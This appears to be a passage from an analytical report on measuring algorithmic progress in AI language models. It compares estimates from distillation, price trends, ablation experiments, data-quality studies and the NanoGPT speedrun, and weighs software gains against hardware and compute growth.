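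Suppose the best model in the world took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and has a capability of 2.0. By distillation, a second developer gets nearly the same capability from 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so catching up has become 33 times cheaper. But the first developer still has 10²⁵ FLOP and no stronger model to learn from, so its best model stays at 2.0. Someone who multiplied its compute by 33 would predict:

- gain in capability = 0.168 × ln 33 ≈ 0.59

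That is more than a year of normal progress at the frontier, but none of that progress would happen. The saving also leaves out the larger model's training. Anyone starting from nothing would have to train both models, which costs more than training the larger one alone.

The separation is less clear in practice because a company can train a very large model, keep it private and release a smaller one that learned from it (distillation). Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have made its o3 model partly in this way. Ho and colleagues' main estimate excludes models known to be distilled, but including them only changed it from 6× to 5×. Distillation could still be important, because developers often don't disclose it and the "undistilled" group may contain many distilled models.

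At the frontier, Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of 0.3 units a year at fixed compute (range 0.1 to 0.5), slightly more than half of the total gain of 0.55. Their formula predicts the remaining 0.25 if training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year. A more direct comparison of frontier models with later ones that used about the same compute gave a median gain of 0.4 units a year, with results ranging from 0.1 to 1.6.

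Comparing models further apart in time avoids some of the noise. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) used the same training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but scored far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this corresponds to progress of 2× to 5× a year. If gpt-oss-20b learned from larger models, part of this progress is also catching up.

### What falling prices add

Prices are easier to observe than training compute, which many companies keep secret. But prices reflect the cost of running a model, which can fall even when training takes just as much compute. For example, a developer can train a smaller network on more text until it matches a larger one. The smaller network needs less compute for each answer, though it may have needed more for training. Prices also fall when chips become cheaper or companies accept lower profits.

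In 2025, Epoch AI found that the price per token at a fixed level of performance had fallen by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the level. For GPT-4's level on PhD-level science questions, the fall was 40×. But a price per token misses the longer answers of reasoning models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied prices by the number of tokens used, to get the cost of running a whole benchmark. They compared models from April 2024 to November 2025 with this formula:

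- log(cost) = constant + b₁ × performance + b₂ × time

Here performance is the log-odds of a correct answer, and b₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. The estimate includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score.

| | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Mathematics (mock AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in cost, all companies | 5.3× (2.4× to 11.5×) | 11.7× (5.3× to 25.9×) |
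| Open-weight models only | 4.6× (2.2× to 9.6×) | 4.7× (1.9× to 11.3×) |
| After removing cheaper hardware | 3.2× (1.5× to 6.8×) | 3.3× (1.4× to 7.9×) |

All intervals are 90%. The second row corrects for profit margins by using open-weight models. Anyone can download these models and sell access to them, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. The third row divides by the yearly improvement in hardware, which leaves around 3× a year for algorithms in the broad sense, including better training data.

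Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, so they divided by 1/0.7, or 1.43. The source they cite reports a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, so the divisor should be 1.3, which would give results of about 3.5× and 3.6×. The choice of models matters more, because the 3× figure describes the best-value models rather than typical ones. Across all the open-weight models with science scores, including those that were poor value, the price fell by only 1.2× a year, less than the improvement in hardware.

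Overall, the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of science scores and 1.7 a year for the lowest. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models were larger and produced longer answers.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, extended the record with five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost of a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023:

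- yearly factor = (1/0.53)⁴ ≈ 13

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of this work, reports that the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That 725-fold fall works out at about 80× a year, which is far from typical. The cost of reaching a given score fell fastest just after a model first reached it, at 75× a year, and the rate slowed to 4.7× a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors match it. If so, the early rates partly measure shrinking profits. Unlike the 3× figure, the 13× figure also includes the effect of cheaper hardware, and some companies may be selling below cost.

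A broader price index fell much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models with an estimate of each model's quality. Quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year over 2025 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2 each year. Quality-adjusted prices per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. The two estimates probably differ mainly because Roodman followed the cheapest way to reach each score, while Zhu's index also covers models that a careful buyer would avoid.

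Zhu also repeated the calculation without benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the estimated yearly change in price shifted by 0.49 log points, a factor of 1.6. Ho and colleagues point out that the *Rosetta Stone* scale's rankings match users' experience, but that scale could also rank models correctly and still give the wrong rate of improvement.

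### The estimates side by side

The table includes Ho's best guess, from a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, and a statistical estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker that Ho listed in the same newsletter.

| Estimate | Target | Period | Method | Yearly factor | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Training compute for a given prediction error | 2012–2023 | Fitted scaling law | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
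| Ho and colleagues, main method | Training compute for a given capability | To 2025 | Slope from Llama models | 6× | 1× to 50× (across generations) |
| Same paper, regression | Same | To 2025 | Fit to compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| Same paper, direct method | Same | To 2025 | Lines through record-low compute | 10× | 2× to 400× (across bands) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Same, mostly the main run | To 2025 | Statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
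| Scher, median | Training compute for a given benchmark average | 2023–2025 | Lines through record-low compute | 16× | 2× to 30,000× (across scores) |
| Scher, weighted | Same | 2023–2025 | Same | 60× | Same |
| Scher, overall guess | Same | 2023–2026 | Judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Ho and Berg | Gain from reasoning models | 2024–2025 | Compute-equivalent gain | 10× once, not yearly | 1× to 100× (across pairs) |
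| Ho, best guess | Training compute, all stages | Early 2026 | Judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |
| Epoch AI | Price per token for a given score | Three years to 2025 | Price trends | 40× at GPT-4's level in science | 9× to 900× (across levels) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given score | 2024–2025 | Regression on prices | 5× to 10× | 2.4× to 26× (90%) |
| Same paper, adjusted | Computation to run a model at a given score | 2024–2025 | Margins and hardware removed | 3× | 1.4× to 7.9× (90%) |
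| Roodman | Cost of a given score | 2023–2026 | Cheapest model for each score | 13× | 4.7× to 75× (by age of level) |
| Zhu | Posted price at a given quality | 2025–2026 | Price index | 2× | Shifts by 1.6× with the benchmarks used |

Most of the training estimates use Epoch AI's database of compute figures, so they share its errors and can't be averaged as if they were independent. Ho's 10× a year is a reasonable central guess for how fast the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. It is less suitable for predicting how far the best model would advance with a fixed amount of training compute, because in most of the data behind it, gains from new methods can't be separated from gains made by learning from larger models.

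## Training experiments that trace the gains to particular inventions and to better data

Ho's best guess is that software progress is 10× a year, which would mean a model needs about a millionth of the training compute to match one released six years earlier. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* applies this to OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. Both are Transformers, and although DeepSeek-V3 improves on GPT-2's design in several ways, it is hard to see how those improvements could account for a factor of a million.

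Gundlach and colleagues trained models with and without particular inventions to find which ones explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for language models up to 2023. In small models they found less than a hundredth of that gain. They attribute most of the rest to two changes that save more when a developer uses more compute.

### What each invention adds to a small model

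For the ablations, the researchers started from a small modern Transformer and put back one older component at a time.

| Change | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Replacing the optimiser SGD with AdamW | 1.67× |
| Using a simpler normalisation formula | 1.09× |
| Changing the learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |
| Replacing the optimiser Adam with AdamW | about 1× |

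The optimiser is the rule that adjusts the network's parameters during training. Normalisation rescales the numbers that pass between layers so they don't become too large or too small.

The separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but making all the changes together saved only 7.9×. In the first version of the paper, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the changes that turn a 2017-style Transformer into a modern one should have saved 3.5× but saved only 1.3×. This is probably because several inventions fix the same weakness. If better normalisation already makes training stable, a better optimiser has less left to improve. Multiplying the savings from separate papers will therefore usually overstate progress.

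Some inventions are hard to test in small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research. They used gains of 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3× for better datasets, and about 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens.

- total for small models = 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

That leaves a factor of almost 300 to explain.

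### Why the Transformer's advantage grows

Before 2017, the usual network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory). It reads one token at a time and keeps a summary of the text so far. A Transformer can compare each token directly with all the earlier ones in the passage.

Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at eight widths on the same web text. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 11.2 million. For each design, the researchers fitted a line to the lowest loss at each amount of compute C:

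- Transformer: L − E = a / C^p
- LSTM: L − E = b / C^q

They set E, the floor on the loss, at 1.9. The exponents p and q determine how steeply the loss falls. If an LSTM reaches some loss with compute C, the Transformer needs an amount proportional to C^(q/p) to match it. So the compute-equivalent gain is:

- f(C) = constant × C^(1 − q/p)

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. The Transformer's exponent was higher, so its gain grew with scale. Epoch AI quotes figures from the first version of the paper, in which the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

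Most later inventions did not make the line much steeper. Switching from the 2017-style Transformer to the modern one, or training Transformers with AdamW instead of SGD, shifted the line but left the exponent almost the same.

A small experiment can easily miss that a gain depends on scale. Comparing the two designs at 10¹⁵ FLOP would have shown a saving of 6 to 8 times, with no sign that it might reach the hundreds. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model's developers test for this with a "ladder" of models that have about 300 million to 6 billion parameters. They try every proposed change on the ladder before training the full model, which has 23 billion active parameters, and accept a change only if it reliably saves compute at every step.

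### Dividing compute between the network and the text

The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting a rule of thumb. Training compute grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger network and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger network. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 recommended increasing network size and the amount of text at about the same rate. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times as much text. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reports that Chinchilla beat Gopher.

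Gundlach and colleagues calculated the saving without training any models. They assumed that the Chinchilla law is correct:

- L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

They then used the law to predict the loss from following each recommendation. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for leading models in 2023, the formulas give:

| Recommendation | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
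| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 2.22 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 370 billion | 2.12 |

A developer following the Chinchilla rule could reach the higher loss of 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute. This gain changes with scale in an unusual way:

| Training compute (FLOP) | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁰ | 10²² | 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving from the Chinchilla rule | 2.6× | 1.1× | 1.2× | 3.4× | 18× |

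Kaplan's rule makes networks too small at 10¹⁶ FLOP and far too large at 10²⁴. The two rules agree near 10¹⁹. Later research traced Kaplan's error to the small size of the test models, the way the team counted parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. The mistake had little effect until training runs became very large, which is probably why it lasted two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds that anyone looking for it would have had to pay for many large runs.

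### From 6,930× to 3,360×

Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and combined the gains. In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, they accounted for a 6,930-fold improvement. The abstract for ICML 2026, a major AI conference, has the same figure, but they lowered it to 3,360-fold in the November 2026 revision.

| Source of the gain | First version | Revised version |
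|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule | 725× | 352× |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 3.7× |
| Changes that save the same at every scale | 2.6× | 2.6× |
| Total | 6,930× | 3,360× |

In the revised version, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain measured in doublings:

- log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 0.88

Ho and colleagues' estimate is still 6.5 times as large. Better datasets, better tokenisers and many small inventions may fill that gap.

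The total halved because the LSTM comparison depends so heavily on the exponents. Suppose the Transformer's exponent is 0.094, as in one of the paper's fits, and the LSTM's is 0.062. When compute grows a millionfold, roughly the distance from the experiments to the leading models of 2023, the gain grows by this factor:

- (10⁶)^(1 − 0.062/0.094) ≈ 110

If the LSTM's exponent were 0.057 instead, the factor would double to about 230, even though a difference of 0.005 is far too small to notice on a graph of the experiments.

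In the revised paper's sensitivity test, different slopes gave totals from 485× to 35,860×. The experiments are therefore consistent with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000×, but they don't confirm it, because they are equally consistent with a total about 45 times smaller. Their evidence that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs is much stronger than their evidence for the exact gain at 10²² FLOP.

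### The same models can show 63% growth or none

Gains that depend on scale create a problem for any yearly rate of improvement. Suppose a developer trains a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer every year using the same method but 4.2 times as much compute each time, which is how fast the compute of leading models has grown. Suppose also that the first model is 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM.

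| Year | Compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000× | 2× |
| 1 | 4.2 | 1,630× | 2× |
| 2 | 17.6 | 2,660× | 2× |
| 3 | 74 | 4,330× | 2× |
| Yearly growth | | 63% | 0% |

Gundlach and colleagues treat the mixture-of-experts saving as a constant 2×, so there is no progress when the reference algorithm is a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token. When the reference is an LSTM, progress is 63% a year, even though the example includes no new inventions.

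The arithmetic is right in both columns, but the 63% is of little use to a developer trying to predict next year's progress. It measures the extra compute an LSTM would need at a scale where nobody would train one. Sherry and Thompson's survey had a similar problem with its naive first algorithms.

Part of the yearly gain that Ho and colleagues measured must be of this kind, since their formula attributes to the passage of time any improvement beyond a fixed benefit from compute. If the Transformer's advantage grew tenfold between 2018 and 2025 only because models became larger, such a formula would show algorithmic progress of 39% a year.

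Holding compute fixed removes this effect. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the first version of the paper implies a total gain of 155×. Forethought spreads this gain over 2017 to 2025 and gets a doubling about every 13 months, compared with every 7 months when compute grows as it actually did. Over 2012 to 2023, the period Ho and colleagues' estimate is meant to cover, the same gain is a doubling every 18 months, or 1.58× a year. Nearly all of it comes from a single change, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, so even the slower rate doesn't reflect a steady flow of inventions.

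### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the conclusion is about models trained with at least 100,000 times as much compute, which Epoch AI calls "heroically extrapolating". The models were also very weak. At a loss of 5.3, the level used in the small-scale comparison, a model's predictions are as uncertain as an even choice among 200 tokens. The experiments don't rule out that the two lines become parallel, or diverge faster, somewhere above 10¹⁷ FLOP.

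Hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training, are another source of error. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for Transformers at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate of each design with equal effort, but turning off one setting that LSTM researchers used to recommend still lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. If other changes of this size remain undiscovered, the gap between LSTMs and Transformers is smaller than it looks. Researchers also long thought that the optimizer SGD was far worse than Adam for training Transformers, until someone found settings that nearly closed the gap.

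However, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had found that Transformers scale better than LSTMs because they make better use of long passages, so the experiments probably understate the Transformer's advantage.

The assumed floor E also matters. Gundlach and colleagues set it at 1.9, while other studies of similar text found 1.68 to 2.01. *LeRoPE* (2026), a study of how Transformers represent the position of each token, shows that such a fit can leave the floor very uncertain. With five model sizes, any floor from 0.3 to 1.0 fitted the data well, and some of those values implied that its new method was less efficient, even though the method's loss was lower at every size.

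#### Scale-dependent gains in larger experiments

Later work with more compute supports the general idea. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) tested Transformers that gain layers partway through training. They found the best settings separately for each design, so the comparison doesn't favour whichever one people have studied longest. The compute saving was 1.55× at 10²⁰ FLOP. They also trained a model with eight times as much compute as any in their fit, and its loss matched the predicted curve, with a saving of 1.8×. They project a saving of 2.7× at 10²⁵ FLOP.

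This is stronger evidence than the LSTM comparison because it tests the extrapolation, though only over a factor of eight. It also suggests scale-dependent gains can be modest. The projected saving less than doubles from 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas a Transformer's gain over an LSTM would grow about 50-fold at the rate in the 63% example.

Mixture-of-experts designs may also belong in the scale-dependent group. Forethought cites two studies that estimate their saving, one at 7× with 10²² FLOP and the other at 20× with 10²⁰, and in both the saving grows with scale. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but both are well above the 2× that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. If they are roughly right, the modern models in the 63% example would show some yearly progress against dense Transformers too. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* lists this design among the reasons DeepSeek-V3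 needed 2.8 million GPU-hours for its final training run, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model needed 30.8 million on more powerful chips.

The paper stops at 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models. It also measures only loss for a given number of operations. Many inventions make training more stable or let a very large run spread over thousands of chips, but barely reduce the operations needed to train a small model.

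### The argument that most progress is better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training text, so their experiments can't measure what better text contributes. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better text explains a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on more text, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmark tests. Millidge expects that Llama 2 would still do better on text that nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

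AI companies clearly value such data. Two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and Millidge thinks most of that revenue came from the large AI developers. But the Qwen3 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because training on a larger dataset also takes more compute. Millidge acknowledged having no detailed evidence and proposed a test in which 2022 and 2025 model designs would each be trained on both 2022 and 2025 data, with equal compute. Fichte and colleagues used the same setup to compare old and new solvers on old and new computers.

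In September 2026, Patel and Han reported a larger version of that experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, contains pages that a trained classifier selected as likely to improve a model. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

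| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total saving | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0× | 1.51× (1.45 to 1.57) |
| Better model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× (1.19 to 1.29) |
| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× (1.49 to 1.65) |

Measured in doublings, data accounts for about two-thirds of the two separate gains. Multiplying the two separate savings, 12.0 and 3.7, gives 44, nearly three times the joint saving of 15. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. That may be true of scores, but the savings in compute clearly can't be multiplied. One possible reason is that the combined recipe needs much less compute to reach the 2019 score, and the newer recipe helps less at that smaller scale.

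The result also depends on the tests. The Pile, a varied dataset, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because legal opinions, patents and computer code don't help much with general-knowledge questions. The datasets could rank quite differently on programming tests. Patel and Han also tuned little besides the learning rate, and they expect the true uncertainty for the model recipes to be larger than their ranges suggest.

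#### Does data quality matter less in large models?

A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text. Patel and Han suspect that a large model can also learn from low-quality text, and may do better with a huge unfiltered dataset than with a small excellent one repeated dozens of times. Forethought cites a paper which claims that filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all.

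The choice of dataset still mattered in a much larger experiment. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites Nvidia's tests of 8-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens. Each run took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, thousands of times more than Patel and Han's largest runs. The average score over ten tests was 60.1 with Nvidia's own dataset, 57.0 with DCLM and 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu. That 7-point spread was larger than the gain from the architectural change the paper studied. All three datasets are high-quality, so the comparison doesn't test Patel and Han's suspicion about unfiltered text.

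The data explanation and the scale explanation can both be true. Gundlach and colleagues start from LSTMs, so the Transformer accounts for most of their total. Patel and Han start from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and their largest runs are near the scale where the Chinchilla correction saves almost no compute. Data can be the main source of gains in small models since 2019 even if the Transformer produced most of the progress since 2012.

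Better data could also explain some recent progress. Epoch AI points out that capabilities rose in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, so little of that rise could have come from gains that depend on larger runs.

### Progress with the data held fixed

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses a public competition, the NanoGPT speedrun, to estimate progress with the training data held fixed. Entrants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset as quickly as possible, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The organisers record the code and training time of every winning entry. Between 2024 and 2026, entrants cut the time roughly 30-fold. Nearly all of that speedup came from doing fewer operations, while using the chips more fully contributed only about 1.1×.

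Gundlach spreads the gain over seven years because the competition began with a copy of GPT-2's 2019 design:

- yearly factor = 30^(1/7) ≈ 1.6

This is close to the 1.58× a year at 10¹⁸ FLOP in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, but the agreement is partly a coincidence, because their figure includes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the speedrun starts after it. For 2019 to 2023, which both cover, the experiments predict a total gain of 2.85×, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.77×. Gundlach suggests that some speedrun tricks work only for this model size or this target, and that the experiments missed some inventions. Averaging over seven years also assumes that the gains came steadily, but entrants made all the recorded improvements in about two years.

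Gundlach also used attempts to reproduce GPT-2 to estimate how much better data contributed. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, with fewer than 30 billion tokens of the educational dataset FineWeb-Edu. The original was probably trained on about 100 billion, so Karpathy needed 3 to 4 times fewer tokens. Matching the smallest GPT-2 took about 10 times fewer.

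Much of this saving may have come from using data better. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, while Karpathy trained his version on fresh text once and divided compute more sensibly between parameters and text. Gundlach thinks that higher data quality alone, with the same amount of text, produced a 2- to 4-fold saving over the period. Patel and Han's figure of 12× is much higher, but it covers a longer period and includes the move from about 9 billion tokens to far larger collections. Gundlach finds the data explanation more convincing for specialised tests such as FrontierMath, where developers can collect or write material that suits the test.

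### A rival breakdown

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides progress into improvements to the core learning method, techniques for handling long passages, optimisation for particular hardware, better data, and changes that efficiency figures can't measure, such as teaching a model to reason. It estimates that improvements to the core method since 2018, not counting the Transformer, total less than 10×, or about 30% a year. That is close to Patel and Han's 24% a year for model recipes and lower than the speedrun's 60%. All three are far below the 3× a year that Epoch AI quotes for software progress as a whole.

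The main dispute is over the optimisation category. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithms and more efficient use of hardware together improved results by about 4× a year. The post argues that much of this is probably double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity that it can use falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers' 1.5-fold improvement is real, but anyone who also counts all the new chips as extra compute would count it twice. Such improvements are also limited, since no one can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. The post's author admits to having no experience of training language models, and Amodei may be including better data, so double counting is a plausible but unproven explanation of the 4× figure.

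As a check, the post compares the cost of GPT-2 with that of nanochat, Karpathy's recent model of similar ability. OpenAI's training run cost about $43,000 in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. The suggested split is:

- 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning method) × 2.5 (optimisation) × 8 (better data) = 600

The author chose the last three factors to fit the total, so the match isn't independent evidence for any of them. The hardware factor is also uncertain. It is based on 30% annual growth in the operations a dollar buys, but Gundlach compared the rental prices and peak speeds of the actual chips and found an 11-fold improvement between 2019 and 2024 alone. With that figure, hardware would explain nearly twice as much of the fall, and the other three factors together would come to about 55 instead of 100.

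## Comparing algorithmic and hardware gains on equal terms

In the nanochat example, using a different measure of hardware progress nearly halved the saving attributed to better methods and data. Every comparison of algorithms with hardware has this problem, because "hardware progress" can mean more transistors on a chip, a faster processor, more computation for a dollar, or more computation used.

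### Four measures of hardware progress

| Measure | Yearly factor | Over 7 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 1.41× | 11× | 32× |
| Speed of a single processor | 1.105× | 2× | 2.7× |
| AI-chip computation per dollar | 1.49× | 16× | 54× |
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5× | 78,000× | 9.8 million× |

The last two columns simply extend each yearly rate.

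Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. *Neuromorphic engineering* reports 2,300 transistors for microprocessors of the early 1970s and 200 billion for a modern graphics processor. That is about 26.4 doublings, which would take 53 years at two years each, close to the actual time between the chips, so the rule has held up well.

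Processors have not improved nearly that fast. *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) reports that scores on SPECint, the benchmark that Sherry and Thompson used, grew 26.2% a year on the 1992 version, 14.2% on the 2000 version and 10.5% on the 2017 version. The average desktop computer of 2025 was a little over 100 times as fast as that of 1992. Over the same period, transistor counts that doubled every two years would have grown 93,000-fold.

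For decades, smaller transistors switched faster and used less power, so manufacturers could keep raising processors' clock speeds. This trend ended around 2005 to 2007. *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) suggests that SPEC benchmark scores still rise because of faster memory, larger caches and better prediction of which instruction comes next.

Computation per dollar has grown faster. Epoch AI divided the computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, and found growth of 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then rose to about 100% as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A longer comparison gives the same average. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016:

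- yearly factor = 37^(1/9) ≈ 1.49

Most of the studies of AI costs assumed hardware gains of 30% to 41% a year, so they probably credited algorithms with some of the gain from cheaper chips. But the 49% figure is based on the peak speeds that manufacturers advertise, and real programs run slower. Its prices for Google's chips are also roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while its prices for Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's profit. This is partly why one Google chip appears nearly six times as cost-effective as Nvidia's H100.

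The compute used to train leading language models has grown fastest by far, at 5× a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Training costs have grown 3.5× a year, so most of the increase comes from higher spending. The remaining factor of 1.43 (5 divided by 3.5) is close to the yearly gain in computation per dollar.

Epoch AI also split the growth since 2018 into its physical causes. Chips became 1.41× faster each year, developers used 1.69× as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53× as long. Measured in doublings, faster chips account for only 27% of this growth. Longer runs contributed about a third, but runs may soon stop getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense and that leading developers will reach this length around 2027.

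### One algorithmic gain, several verdicts

*True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* quotes OpenAI's 2020 announcement of the AlexNet result, which compared the 44-fold saving with an 11-fold "cost improvement" from Moore's law over the same seven years. By that measure, the algorithmic gain was four times the hardware gain. Single-processor speed grew about 2.5-fold in seven years at the rate of the 2007 SPECint version, so the algorithmic gain was nearly 18 times as large. But the total compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold by 2018, which is thousands of times the algorithmic gain.

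The comparison for textbook problems also depends on which hardware rate is used. At an input size of a million, the median algorithm family in Sherry and Thompson's survey improved by 15% a year, well below the survey's hardware rate of 32% but above the recent SPECint rate of 10.5%. For a family that went from n² steps to n over 40 years, the input size at which algorithms overtake hardware falls from 66,000 items at the 32% rate to about 54 (1.105⁴⁰) at the SPECint rate. But using the SPECint rate is unfair to hardware, because it compares decades of algorithmic progress with only recent hardware growth, and improvements to textbook algorithms have also become rarer since the 1970s.

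For language models, the comparison depends on scale. Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, gives a gain of about 45× from 2012 to 2023. Estimates of algorithmic gains at the scale of leading models are far larger, at 3,360× and 22,000×. For small models, Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of 7.9×, or about 16× with mixture-of-experts designs, which is less than Moore's law. Adding their more uncertain estimates for better data and tokenisers raises the total to about 80× at most. So for small models, hardware and algorithms improved by broadly similar amounts, and the large advantage for algorithms depends on extrapolating to much larger models.

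Converting everything to the same unit doesn't make it comparable. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, expresses several trends in doublings per year:

- doublings per year = log₂(gain) / years

Moore's law comes to 0.5 doublings a year and the AlexNet result to 0.75. The price of matching GPT-3.5 on a general-knowledge test fell 280-fold in two years, or 4.1 doublings a year. Lu warns that the AlexNet and GPT-3.5 figures measure different things. The price fell partly because chips became cheaper, so comparing all 4.1 doublings with Moore's law as algorithmic progress would count hardware gains on both sides.

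### Dividing the growth of effective compute

If developers use 5 times as much compute and their methods become 3 times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold. Shares of a product only make sense in doublings, or any other logarithm. With a for the yearly factor from software and c for the yearly factor from compute:

- software share = log a / (log a + log c)
- for a = 3 and c = 5: 1.58 doublings / (1.58 + 2.32) ≈ 41%

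The table gives the share for several estimates of software progress. The 1.6× rate is from the NanoGPT speedrun, which keeps the training data fixed. The range of 2× to 50× is Ho's 80% interval around a best guess of 10×.

| Yearly software gain | Software share, with all growth in compute (5×) | Software share, with computation per dollar only (1.49×) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 23% | 54% |
| 2× | 30% | 63% |
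| 3× | 41% | 73% |
| 10× | 59% | 85% |
| 50× | 71% | 91% |

Uncertainty about compute growth hardly affects the 41% figure, but the rate of software progress is not well known. Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth is 4× to 6×, which keeps the figure between 38% and 44%.

The middle column includes the effect of higher spending, while the right-hand column compares software improvements with cheaper computation alone. When software improves 3× a year, it accounts for 41% of the growth in effective compute, cheaper computation for 15%, and higher spending for the rest. At 10× a year, cheaper computation accounts for only 10%. On either estimate, cheaper computation contributed least of the three, so the "hardware" side of a debate about algorithms versus hardware is often mostly spending.

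The 10× row probably overstates the role of software at the frontier, because part of that rate comes from learning from stronger models.

### The "secret sauce" study

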